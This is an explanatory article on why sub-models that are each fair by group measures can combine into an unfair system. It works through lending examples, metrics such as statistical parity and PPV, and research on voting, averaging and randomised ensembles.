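# Why fair sub-models can combine into an unfair system

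## Sub-models, ways of combining them, and measures of group fairness

Many automated decisions about people combine several statistical models. A bank might average the outputs of a few credit models, and a group of hospitals might merge models that each hospital trained on its own patients. In some newer systems, language models exchange messages about a case before producing an answer. A sub-model is a component whose output or parameters the system combines with those of others to reach a decision. Research on group fairness compares decisions across groups of people, such as men and women, using rates like the share of each group that gets a loan.

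Much fairness research studies a single model used once. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, began the theoretical study of combined models. They call a component "fair in isolation" when it satisfies some definition of fairness on its own. They prove that such components can form an unfair system, and that components that appear unfair can form a fair one if carefully combined. Testing components separately therefore reveals very little about whether the whole system is fair.

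### A lender with three sub-models

Suppose a lender receives applications from two groups, A and B, and wants to lend to people who will repay. It has three sub-models, one trained on past repayment records, one on bank account transactions, and one on job and income data. Each gives an applicant a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when repayment looks more likely. A threshold turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, everyone who scores above 0.5 gets the loan. A classifier is any procedure that ends in a yes-or-no decision, so a score with a threshold is a classifier, and so is the lender's whole system.

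Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) note in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. A lower threshold approves more of the people who would repay, but also more of those who would not. Group-specific thresholds are separate cut-offs that the lender sets for each group after training to equalise a chosen rate.

Now the lender tests each sub-model for equal treatment of A and B, and all three pass. Whether the lender's final decision also passes depends on which test the lender used and on the aggregation rule, the procedure that combines several outputs into one decision. *OxEnsemble* (2025) examines the same question for ensembles, in which every sub-model, called a member, judges the same case. It considers whether fairness enforced on each member transfers to the ensemble.

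### Ways of combining

Suppose an applicant's three scores are 0.90, 0.45 and 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the first member would approve the applicant and the other two would refuse.

Under random selection, the lender picks one member at random for each applicant and uses that member's decision. This applicant has a one in three chance of approval. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compare this rule to courts that assign each case to a randomly chosen judge. They also describe an equivalent procedure in which every member decides and the lender then draws the final answer at random, with the probability of a yes equal to the share of members who said yes.

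A soft vote averages the scores and compares the average with the threshold. The average here is 0.58, so the applicant gets the loan. A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that start training from different random states. Deep ensembles typically combine their members by soft vote, according to *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025).

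A hard vote first turns each score into a yes or no, then takes the majority. The same applicant, with the same scores, now loses two to one, because the hard vote ignores that one member was very confident and the other two were nearly undecided. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) describes a similar loss of information in tasks with more than two possible answers, where a majority vote discards everything about the runners-up.

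Logical OR approves an applicant if at least one sub-model does, and logical AND approves only if all of them do. Our applicant passes under OR and fails under AND. These rules often arise without anyone designing them. For example, a borrower who applies to three banks needs only one to approve the loan. In Dwork and Ilvento's college example, a student needs admission to at least one college and enough financial aid to attend it, which is an OR of several ANDs.

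The lender can also use an applicant's features to choose one sub-model for that applicant. For example, an applicant with no repayment history might go to the sub-model that uses bank account data. Unlike random selection, this can make the choice of sub-model depend on the applicant's group. A mixture of experts instead combines all the sub-models, with weights that vary with the applicant's features. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) contrasts it with a plain mixture, whose weights are the same for everyone.

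In parameter averaging, the lender combines the sub-models before scoring any applicants. It averages their trained weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, to get a single merged model. *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (2025) replaces a vote with this method, which avoids running several models for each prediction. The merged model's score for our applicant may be far from the average of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.40, because a neural network's output does not change in proportion to its weights.

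Finally, language models can be combined by having them discuss a case. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, gave sets of three different language models the same credit or income profile. Each model saw the others' answers and reasons and could revise its own, for up to five rounds or until all three agreed. If they never agreed, the last model's answer became the final decision. The result therefore depends on what the models write to one another as well as on their first answers.

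### Four measures from one table

To test any of this the lender needs a number. The table shows decisions on 100 applicants from each group, together with whether each applicant would in fact repay. (A real lender learns this only for people it approves, which is a serious practical problem; assume here that it knows.)

| | Group A, would repay | Group A, would default | Group B, would repay | Group B, would default |
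|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 8 | 28 | 18 |
| Refused | 12 | 32 | 12 | 42 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The base rate is the share of a group that would repay, which is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. A group gap is the difference between the groups in a stated rate. Every gap below is group B's rate minus group A's, so a negative gap means group B has the lower rate. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper on an open-source toolkit for measuring bias, uses the same convention, subtracting the privileged group's rate from the other group's. Schweighofer and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so signs need checking before anyone compares two papers.

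Statistical parity difference (SPD) is the gap between two groups in the share of people who get the positive decision. The lender approves 46 of 100 people in group B and 56 of 100 in group A, so SPD is 0.46 − 0.56 = −0.10. SPD is easy to compute because it doesn't require knowing who would repay. But Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could approve well-qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, and still have an SPD of zero if the approval rates matched.

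In *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022) examined a nine-member ensemble on German credit data, a small and widely used dataset. The ensemble's SPD between women and men was −0.203 under a soft vote and −0.195 under a hard vote. Removing two members brought the soft vote's SPD to −0.148, even though both were fair when tested alone.

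Equal opportunity difference (EOD) is the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of people deserving the positive decision who receive it. Here, the lender approves 28/40 = 0.70 of would-be repayers in group B and 48/60 = 0.80 in group A, so EOD is also −0.10.

Average odds difference is the mean of EOD and the gap in false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan, which is 18/60 = 0.30 in group B and 8/40 = 0.20 in group A, a gap of +0.10. EOD is −0.10, so the average odds difference is (0.10 − 0.10)/2 = 0. Because the two gaps cancel, the lender looks perfectly fair by this measure, even though applicants who would repay are less likely to get a loan in group B than in group A, and would-be defaulters are more likely to get one.

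Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation and gives 0.10. AIF360 has a separate function for each version, and calls the signed one average odds difference and the absolute one average odds error. Naming is less consistent in research papers. Gohar and colleagues use the signed formula and Schweighofer and colleagues use the absolute one, but both call it average odds difference. A reported value near zero can therefore mean either that the differences are small or that they cancel out.

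Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people the lender approved who are truly positive. It is 28/46, or 61%, in group B and 48/56, or 86%, in group A. This gap of 25 percentage points is by far the largest of the four, and it means that an approval is much weaker evidence of repayment in group B.

### Why the measures disagree

Suppose the lender changes its decisions so that it approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. Group A's numbers don't change. In group B the lender now approves 32 repayers and 12 defaulters, or 44 people. EOD is zero, and so are both versions of average odds difference. But SPD has moved from −0.10 to −0.12, and PPV in group B is 32/44, or 73%, still below group A's 86%. Even a lender with perfect foresight would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, for an SPD of −0.20. Hardt and colleagues criticize SPD because requiring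 it to be zero would rule out a predictor that makes no mistakes.

The arithmetic behind the conflict is short. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an identity that holds within any group. With p for the base rate, and FPR and TPR for the false and true positive rates, it reads:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but differ in p, their false positive rates must differ. If group B had group A's PPV of 6/7 and TPR of 0.80, the identity implies that its false positive rate would be about 9%, compared with 20% in group A. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) concludes that equal opportunity and equal PPV can both hold when base rates differ, but only if false positive rates differ too.

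Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In the Florida data she studied, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At the disputed cut-offs, the score had roughly equal PPV for the two groups but very different error rates. Critics cited the error rates and the developer cited PPV, and both sets of figures were correct.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a general version of the result. They consider three properties a score may have across two groups: the same distribution overall, the same distribution among people with the same true outcome, and the same chance of the outcome at any given score. When base rates differ, a score with any predictive value can have at most one of these properties, unless it predicts perfectly. They also prove that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness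 in general while the groups' data differ, because some further criterion always fails. A system can therefore be called fair only by a specific measure, and an aggregation rule may preserve fairness by one measure but not by another.

### Exact equality and equality within a tolerance

Theorems often assume a gap of exactly zero, but measured gaps are almost never zero. With 100 applicants in each group, a single extra approval changes SPD by 0.01. Many definitions therefore allow some deviation from zero. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) includes a preset tolerance in its definition of statistical parity, and Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, call a predictor ε-fair when the absolute value of its SPD is at most ε.

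Whether a system passes as fair can depend on the tolerance chosen. The lender in the table fails a limit of 0.05 on SPD but passes the "80% rule" that Hardt and colleagues mention from the legal literature, because the ratio of its approval rates is 46/56, or 0.82. The legal weight of such tests can change. In April 2026, the US consumer finance regulator decided to stop using statistical analyses of unintended bias under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations sued over the wider rollback on 29 October.

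Allowing a small tolerance also eases the conflict between measures. Imagine an accurate lender that approves 95% of repayers and 5% of defaulters in both groups. It approves 57 repayers and 2 defaulters in group A, and 38 repayers and 3 defaulters in group B. PPV is then 97% and 93%, so error rates and PPV all agree across the groups to within five percentage points. The identity rules out exact equality but allows this approximate agreement. SPD is still −0.18, which is outside the tolerance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) similarly argues that many models come close to satisfying measures that cannot all hold exactly. The bounds in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) scale with the tolerance divided by the difference in base rates, so a given tolerance leaves less room when the groups' base rates are further apart.

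Combining sub-models can preserve exact equality between groups without preserving approximate equality. Singer and colleagues study a hard vote whose members vote independently of one another within each group, an assumption that often fails when members share training data. They prove that the absolute value of the vote's SPD is at most a multiple of the sum of the members' own gaps. If every member's gap is exactly zero, the vote therefore has no gap either. If every member has a small gap in the same direction, this upper bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of members, and the vote's gap can exceed a tolerance that each member met.

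## Random selection and averaging: when equality carries over

Random selection is the easiest way of combining sub-models to reason about. Suppose the lender draws member 1 with probability p₁, member 2 with probability p₂ and member 3 with probability p₃. Write r₁(A) for the share of group A that member 1 approves, and so on. Each group's expected approval rate is then a weighted average of the members' rates:

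Rate in group A = p₁r₁(A) + p₂r₂(A) + p₃r₃(A)

Rate in group B = p₁r₁(B) + p₂r₂(B) + p₃r₃(B)

If every member approves the same share of both groups, the two lines are equal term by term, which completes the proof. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues make the same argument for true positive rates by counting only the people who would repay.

Subtracting one line from the other shows that the system's group gap is the weighted average of the members' gaps, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. If the members' SPDs are −0.04, −0.02 and +0.03 and the lender draws them equally often, the system's SPD is −0.01. If every member meets a given tolerance, the system therefore meets it too, which a hard vote doesn't guarantee.

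The weights have to be the same for both groups. Suppose one member approves 20% of each group and another approves 60% of each. If the lender uses each member half the time for group A but uses the stricter one three times in four for group B, it approves 40% of A and 30% of B, even though each member approves both groups at the same rate.

The proof also concerns expected rates, and observed rates can still differ by chance. If each group has 100 applicants and every applicant has a 50% chance of acceptance, the groups' acceptance rates will differ by ten percentage points or more about one time in six.

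Grgić-Hlača and colleagues summarise their result by saying that an ensemble of fair classifiers is guaranteed to be fair for several measures. Their proof covers only ensembles that draw one member at random, and they leave other kinds to future work. Gohar and colleagues note this limit when they explain why they measured 168 ensemble models from Kaggle, a site where data scientists share their work. Most ensembles in use vote or average, and a vote can fail to preserve an equality that all its members satisfy.

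### Why positive predictive value is different

The proof works for any rate whose denominator stays the same when the member changes. The approval rate divides by everyone in the group, and the true positive rate divides by everyone in the group who would repay, so neither denominator depends on the classifier. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives the general condition that the set of people a rate averages over cannot depend on the classifier. False positive rates and overall accuracy meet this condition. Positive predictive value doesn't, because it divides by the number of people the classifier approved.

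For example, a lender draws each of two members half the time. Member 1 has a PPV of 0.9 in both groups and member 2 has a PPV of 0.5 in both, so each passes a test for equal PPV. But member 1 approves few people in group A and many in group B, while member 2 does the reverse. The numbers are per 100 applicants in each group.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Even random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: approved | 10 | 40 | 25 |
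| Group A: approved and would repay | 9 | 20 | 14.5 |
| Group A: PPV | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Group B: approved | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Group B: approved and would repay | 36 | 5 | 20.5 |
| Group B: PPV | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Neither member has a gap in PPV, but the combined system has a gap of 24 points. The lender draws the members equally often, but they don't contribute equally to the approvals. In group A, four out of five approvals come from the less reliable member, compared with one in five in group B. The system's PPV is a ratio of averages, which is not the same as the average of the members' PPVs.

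(The mix approves 25% of each group, so its SPD is zero, although the members' SPDs were +0.30 and −0.30. A lender that tests for equal PPV would pass both members and fail the system, and a lender that tests for equal approval rates would do the opposite.)

*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) calls the two kinds of measure linear and linear-fractional. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use the same division and list the false omission rate, the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, alongside PPV on the fractional side. They also use the fact that requiring PPV to stay within some distance of a target fixed in advance is a linear constraint. This suggests a partial remedy, because if every member has a PPV between 0.80 and 0.85 in both groups, the random mix does too. There is no such guarantee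 when each member equalises PPV at a different level, as in the table. Mixing members that equalise both PPV and approval rates also keeps PPV equal, because each member then contributes the same share of the approved pool in A as in B.

### Unequal members that cancel out

If the system's gap is a weighted average of the members' gaps, gaps in opposite directions can cancel. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues give an example with two classifiers. The first accepts two thirds of women and no men, and the second accepts no women and one third of men. If the system randomly picks the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, it accepts 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 of women and 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 of men.

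With two members, each one's weight is the size of the other's gap divided by the sum of both sizes, so the more unequal member gets the smaller weight. This only works if the gaps have opposite signs. If all three of the lender's sub-models disadvantage group B, no set of weights will bring the gap to zero. Two members also leave just one weight to choose, so weights that remove SPD will usually leave some EOD.

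Cancellation can also make a fair system more accurate, because it allows the use of accurate members that would fail a fairness test individually. In another of the paper's examples, people have a single feature, and a higher value indicates a deserving applicant among men but an undeserving one among women. Half of each group is deserving. A single linear classifier, which here means one cut-off on that feature, can equalise approval rates only by accepting everyone or refusing everyone, so it is right 50% of the time. One unequal cut-off accepts exactly the deserving women and no men, and another accepts exactly the deserving men and no women. Each is right 75% of the time, so an even random mix of the two is as well, and the mix accepts a quarter of each group.

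The comparison somewhat favours randomness because the mix is measured only against the best single linear classifier. A rule that approves anyone whom either classifier approves would make no errors and would accept half of each group. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a small example that covers all deterministic classifiers. The only two with equal approval rates accept everybody or nobody, and both have an error of 1/2, while a randomised classifier reduces the error to 3/8. A deterministic rule must give the same answer to everyone with the same features, so when there are only a few distinct kinds of applicant, it can reach only a few approval rates. A randomised rule can also reach the rates in between.

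Agarwal and colleagues used this averaging to build a training method. It trains a sequence of classifiers, each minimising a weighted count of errors. After each round, the method checks which fairness constraints the latest classifier violated and increases the penalties for violating them. For example, if that classifier approved too few people in group B, refusing someone in group B carries a larger penalty in the next round. Training stops when neither a new classifier nor a new set of penalties would improve on the current ones by more than a preset amount. The final system then picks at random from all the classifiers trained, with equal probability. An individual classifier may have a large gap, since only the mix has to satisfy the constraints, up to a small error. The mix can do so because its rates are the averages of the members' rates.

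### Averaging scores without a threshold

The same arithmetic applies to averaging predicted probabilities, as long as they stay probabilities. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras prove a version of this in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) for language models that predict how people voted. Each model is given a survey respondent's profile and names a candidate. The paper then compares each demographic group's predicted Democratic share with the share its members reported.

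Let fₘ be the Democratic share that predictor m gives for some group, t the true share, and λₘ the predictor's weight, with weights that sum to 1. Then:

|Σ λₘfₘ − t| = |Σ λₘ(fₘ − t)| ≤ Σ λₘ|fₘ − t|

The first step uses the fact that the weights sum to 1, and the second is the triangle inequality. The right side is the weighted average of the predictors' own errors, so the combination's error for any group is never larger than that average. If two predictors put a group at 55% and 63% and the truth is 60%, their errors are 5 and 3 points. An even average of the predictions is 59%, an error of 1 point, which is below the limit of 4 points set by the average of their errors.

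The lemma is about each group's distance from the truth, not the gap between groups. If every group's share is within 5 points of the truth, the gap between two groups can still be wrong by 10 points, when one share is too high and the other too low. The argument from random selection applies unchanged to the gap itself, because the system's gap in average score between groups A and B is the weighted average of its members' gaps.

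All of this depends on using the average without rounding it. In the lender's case, an applicant with an average score of 0.58 would have to count as 0.58 of an approval, for instance by getting the loan with a 58% chance. A soft vote rounds 0.58 up to a full approval. Qi and colleagues show how much rounding can change the result. If every voter in a group has a predicted probability of 0.6 of voting Democratic, and 60% of the group did, the average is exactly right. Assigning each voter to the more likely candidate counts all of them as Democratic voters, which raises the group's predicted share from 0.6 to 1.0, an error of 40 percentage points.

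In one study, the choice between averaging and majority vote made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted the votes of about 10,900 respondents across three US presidential elections, with five runs per respondent, and the study combined the runs under each rule. For Claude, the two rules never differed by more than 1.5 points for any group. The majority vote did worse than the average run in 16 of 46 groups, and worse than the worst run in one. But Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents, so the two rules could rarely give different results. Three sub-models trained on different data would disagree far more often, and the choice of rule would matter more.

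The experiment is more informative about what averaging can't fix. Claude put men's Democratic share 8.5 to 10.6 points too low in all three elections and made the same mistake on nearly every run. When all the members err in the same direction by about the same amount, the lemma guarantees only that the average's error will be no larger than theirs.

### Identical applicants with different outcomes

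People usually object to random selection because it can give different answers to two people with identical applications, or to one person who applies twice. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta note in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* that this conflicts with another popular idea of fairness, that similar people should receive similar outcomes.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues give an example in which two classifiers each accept half of the men and half of the women. Both accept the same men, but each accepts exactly the women the other refuses. Using either classifier alone leaves half of the women with no chance. An even random mix of the two gives every woman a 50% chance and keeps the acceptance rates for men and women equal. The researchers argue that the mix is fairer because it spreads the chance of a good outcome evenly among women, which measures that compare groups don't capture.

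Part of the disagreement is over whether "treatment" means the outcome or the chance of it. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, use a formal definition of individual fairness that requires similar people to have similar chances. Random selection meets this requirement for two identical applicants because it always gives them the same chance, even if only one of them gets a loan. It doesn't create extra loans, so half of the women are refused with or without it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, discuss the view that only outcomes matter morally, which would leave no value in spreading chances. They decline to rely on this view because many theorists think that chances do matter for fairness.

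*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that when several people have a claim to something only one can have, a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims at least gives each claim some recognition. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has 49%, it seems unfair to give the second no chance of getting it. Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery could also select someone with a far weaker claim, which would be very unfair.

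They propose holding the lottery only for unclear cases. In one version, they train 11 models on random halves of the data, give a place to everyone all 11 would select, and raffle the remaining places with odds that depend on how many models selected each person. They tested this on Swiss unemployment records, simulating the allocation of places in assistance programmes to people likely to stay out of work for a year. With one type of model, the lottery covered 32% of the places, and the share of places going to people who did stay unemployed for a year fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

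When the lender draws among members, the draw affects only applicants about whom the members disagree. This helps answer one of the objections to randomised decisions that Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) collect in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, which is that the people whose decisions are randomised are merely unlucky, and no harder to judge than anyone else. That objection does apply to methods that scramble some decisions in one group until its error rates match the other's. The objection that randomness wastes information is harder to answer. Noriega-Campero and colleagues would rather collect more information about the unclear cases, which a lender can often do by asking for another document.

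Jain and colleagues limit their argument to scarce goods and exclude criminal justice, where each defendant should be judged separately and not in competition with others. That exclusion is in tension with the comparison to randomly assigned judges that motivated Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. Lending is in between. A lender with a fixed budget has to choose among applicants, but the case for a lottery is weaker if the lender will lend to anyone likely to repay. The public may not want a lottery anyway. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), survey participants strongly disliked choosing at random between models that disagree, and were comfortable with using a more complex model instead.

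In practice, people can also try again. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) describes a hypothetical loan applicant who asks the bank to rerun its randomised model until the answer is yes. If everyone in the example with men and women gets two attempts, the men's results don't change, because the classifiers agree about them, and 50% are still accepted. Each woman's chance of acceptance rises from 50% to 75%, so the groups are no longer equal.

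Cotter and colleagues study ways to keep the group rates while always giving the same application the same answer. One is to compute a random-looking number from the applicant's features and approve the applicant if their chance of approval is at least that number. With many different applicants, the group rates stay close to those of the random system. But two nearly identical applicants can get quite different numbers, and Wu and colleagues prove that in the worst case this treats similar people almost as inconsistently as flipping a coin for each of them. They show that drawing a single number once and using it for everybody preserves individual fairness as well as possible. In the example, though, this would accept half of the men and either every woman or none, depending on the draw. They also offer a compromise in which people with similar features usually share a number, but it requires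 somebody to decide which applicants count as similar.

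## Voting and thresholds: how equal members produce an unequal result

A lender that doesn't want to pick a sub-model at random for each application will usually have the sub-models vote. Each application then gets the same answer every time, but the fairness guarantee of random selection no longer holds. Under voting, a group's approval rate also depends on whether the sub-models approve the same people, which can't be found by testing them one at a time.

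### Counting the votes

Suppose each of the lender's three members approves 60% of group A and 60% of group B, so each has an SPD of zero. In group A, the three members approve the same people, so the majority also approves 60%. In group B, the members' decisions are statistically independent. All three approve 0.6³ = 21.6% of the group, and exactly two approve 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. The majority therefore approves 64.8% of group B, and the system has an SPD of +0.048.

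The gap can be much larger than this. For every 100 applicants, three members with 60% approval rates cast 180 yes votes, and the outcome depends on how those votes are spread. An applicant needs two votes to be approved, so a lone vote or a third vote has no effect. The vote can approve as many as 90 applicants, if each of them gets two votes and the other 10 get none. It can approve as few as 40, if each of them gets all three votes and the other 60 get one each.

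| Per 100 applicants | Three yes votes | Two | One | None | Majority approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members agree on everyone | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Members are independent | 21.6 | 43.2 | 28.8 | 6.4 | 64.8 |
| Most approvals possible | 0 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Fewest approvals possible | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

If group A's votes follow the last row of the table and group B's follow the row above it, the system approves 40% of A and 90% of B. This is a gap of 50 percentage points, even though each of the three members approves both groups at the same rate. The same example works for EOD if the table counts only applicants who would repay.

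If three members each approve a share p of a group, their majority can approve anything from (3p − 1)/2 to 3p/2 of it, within the limits of 0 and 1. That range is 50 percentage points wide whenever p is between one third and two thirds. It narrows as p approaches 0 or 1, so members that each approve 90% produce a majority that approves at least 85%. With five members that each approve 60%, the range is wider, from 33% to 100%.

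Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues did the same arithmetic for accuracy in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, listing all 28 ways in which three classifiers can each be right about exactly six of ten cases. The majority vote was right about 90% of cases at best and 40% at worst. It beat the 64.8% expected from independent classifiers in 12 patterns, matched the individual classifiers' 60% in 11, and fell below 60% in five. These counts aren't probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each pattern is in practice. The extreme patterns are unlikely, since members trained for the same purpose on similar data tend to find the same applicants easy. But even without them, the majority vote can be more accurate for one group than another if the pattern differs between groups.

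### Agreement between pairs isn't enough

A single number per group, such as how often two members agree, is not enough to determine how many people the majority approves. In three of the 28 patterns listed by Kuncheva and colleagues, every pair of members has the same relationship. Put in terms of approvals, any two members both approve four of the ten people, both refuse two, and disagree about four. Yet the majority approves four people in one pattern, six in another and eight in the third.

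The difference is in how often all three members approve the same person. For three members,

majority's approval rate = P₁₂ + P₁₃ + P₂₃ − 2P₁₂₃

where P₁₂ is the share of the group that members 1 and 2 both approve, and P₁₂₃ is the share that all three approve. The subtraction is there because the first three terms count a unanimous approval three times. In these patterns the pairs contribute 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2, and all three members approve 40%, 30% or 20% of people. The majority's rate is therefore 40%, 60% or 80%. An auditor who found 60% agreement between every pair of members in both groups could still miss a gap of 40 points.

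Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, use a different breakdown that works for any number of members. They state it for error rates, but it applies equally to approvals. Let M be the members' average approval rate in a group and V the vote's approval rate. Let a be the average share of yes votes among people the vote approves, and r the average share among people it refuses. Then M = Va + (1 − V)r, which rearranges to

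V = (M − r)/(a − r)

When the members agree on everyone, the average share of members voting yes is 1 among approved people (a) and 0 among rejected people (r), so the vote's approval rate (V) equals the members' average approval rate (M). When the members decide independently and M is 60%, a is about 0.78 and r about 0.27, which again gives a V of 64.8%. A member's own approval rate contributes to M but doesn't determine a or r. With three equally weighted members, a can't be below 2/3 and r can't be above 1/3. For the same M, V is highest, at 90%, when a is 2/3 and r is 0, and lowest, at 40%, when a is 1 and r is 1/3.

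A well-known result is that a majority vote makes at most twice as many errors as its members do on average. This alone does not limit the gap between groups, because a gap is a difference between two rates, and limiting it requires knowing both how high one group's rate can go and how low the other's can. For this reason, Bastian and colleagues conclude that the gap under random selection gives no information about the gap under a vote. The members' actual rates do give some information when they are close to 0 or 100%, because the possible range is then narrow.

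### Soft votes and confidence

Averaging scores also makes the result depend on how far each score is from the threshold, which approval rates don't measure. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two members each approve half of group A and half of group B, but disagree about everyone.

| | Score from the member that approves | Score from the member that refuses | Average | Soft vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
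| Every applicant in group A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | Approved |
| Every applicant in group B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | Refused |

The soft vote approves all of group A and none of group B, the largest gap possible, even though both members have an SPD of zero. Random selection between the same two members would approve half of each group.

The yes vote is more confident than the no vote in group A and less confident in group B. A soft vote approves an applicant when the scores above the threshold exceed it by more in total than the scores below it fall short. It is therefore a hard vote in which each member's vote is weighted in proportion to its confidence about that applicant. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that any soft vote can be written as a hard vote whose weights change from case to case.

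A careful auditor would catch this example, because each member's average score is 0.65 in group A and 0.35 in group B. But checking each member's scores separately isn't enough either. Suppose each member scores half of each group at 0.9 and the other half at 0.2. Each member's scores then have the same distribution in both groups, so its approval rates are equal at every threshold. If the members agree about everyone in group A, the averages there are 0.9 and 0.2, and half the group gets a loan. If they disagree about everyone in group B, every average is 0.55 and the whole group gets one. With scores of 0.8 and 0.1 instead, every average in group B would be 0.45, and nobody there would get a loan.

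In a soft vote, a change in one member's confidence can also change the decision, even if no member's vote changes. The applicant with scores of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.40 passes with an average of 0.58. If an update lowers the first score to 0.60, the average drops to 0.48 and the applicant fails, although all three members still vote as before. An update that makes a member less confident about applicants in group B can therefore change the system's decisions about that group while the member's own approval rate stays the same. *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles* (Kedziora, 2024) gives a similar example with three decision trees and three possible answers. One tree's score for one answer rises from 0.34 to 0.36 and the ensemble's answer changes, even though every tree still ranks the answers in the same order. The paper also proves that every ensemble has at least one of three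 kinds of instability, but this theorem needs three or more possible answers, so it doesn't cover a yes-or-no loan decision.

### How much do members disagree in practice?

Neither kind of vote can overturn a unanimous decision, as long as the members and the average use the same threshold. So any difference between the vote's approval rate and a member's comes from applicants the members disagree about. If members with no gap disagree about 2% of group A and 3% of group B, the vote's gap is at most five percentage points. Disagreement about 30% of each group allows a far larger gap.

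Results from Qi and colleagues fit this limit. Claude's repeated runs almost always agreed, and a majority vote over them changed its largest errors by gender and education by at most 0.1 points. Voting changed Llama's results more. In the 2020 data, its largest error for any racial group fell from 16.9 points with one run to 13.6 with a vote over five. Claude's largest racial error in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 13.5 points despite the high overall agreement, which can hide a good deal of disagreement in one small group.

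Agreement differs between groups in some real systems. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared several models that classify skin images. Patients with the darkest skin were the most likely to get the same result from every model. Dermatologists' outcomes coincided even more than the models' did overall, but without a significant difference by skin tone. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures such overlap by comparing how often every model fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. In its example, two models each get half of the people wrong. If their errors were independent, they would coincide for 25% of people, but they coincide for 50%.

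*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) measures agreement person by person. The study trained 101 models on random resamples of the same data and calculated the chance that two of them agree about a given person. If B₀ of B models say no and B₁ say yes, that chance is

1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1))

The measure of agreement between models is 1 when they all agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, agreement was clearly lower for men than for women on the Adult dataset, which uses US census records to predict who earns over $50,000. On the COMPAS data, the models split almost evenly on nearly a quarter of defendants, which makes those predictions close to arbitrary, but the pattern of agreement was almost identical across racial groups. The measure doesn't show whether the majority voted yes or no, because 70 yes votes out of 100 give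 the same agreement as 30.

Making members fair one at a time may increase disagreement. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023), researchers trained models to predict Brazilian students' exam results and applied several fairness methods to them. The methods cut the gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But with two of the methods, scores for about half of the students varied much more between training runs than before. The researchers also prove that a large enough set of models, each equally accurate for both groups, can give every person conflicting predictions. Averaging up to 30 of the fair models reduced the variation and kept the gap low, but the researchers note that the average isn't guaranteed to satisfy the fairness constraint.

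### Gohar and colleagues' measurements

Gohar and colleagues were among the first to measure on a large scale how fairness carries over from members to ensembles. Most of their 168 ensembles were popular models from Kaggle, and the rest were defaults from a standard software library. The ensembles made predictions on four datasets: Adult, German Credit, the survival of Titanic passengers, and customers' responses to a bank's marketing. The researchers compared women with men in the first three datasets and younger with older customers in the last. Their five fairness measures were SPD, EOD, average odds difference, the ratio of the groups' approval rates, and the Theil index, which measures inequality between individuals as well as groups.

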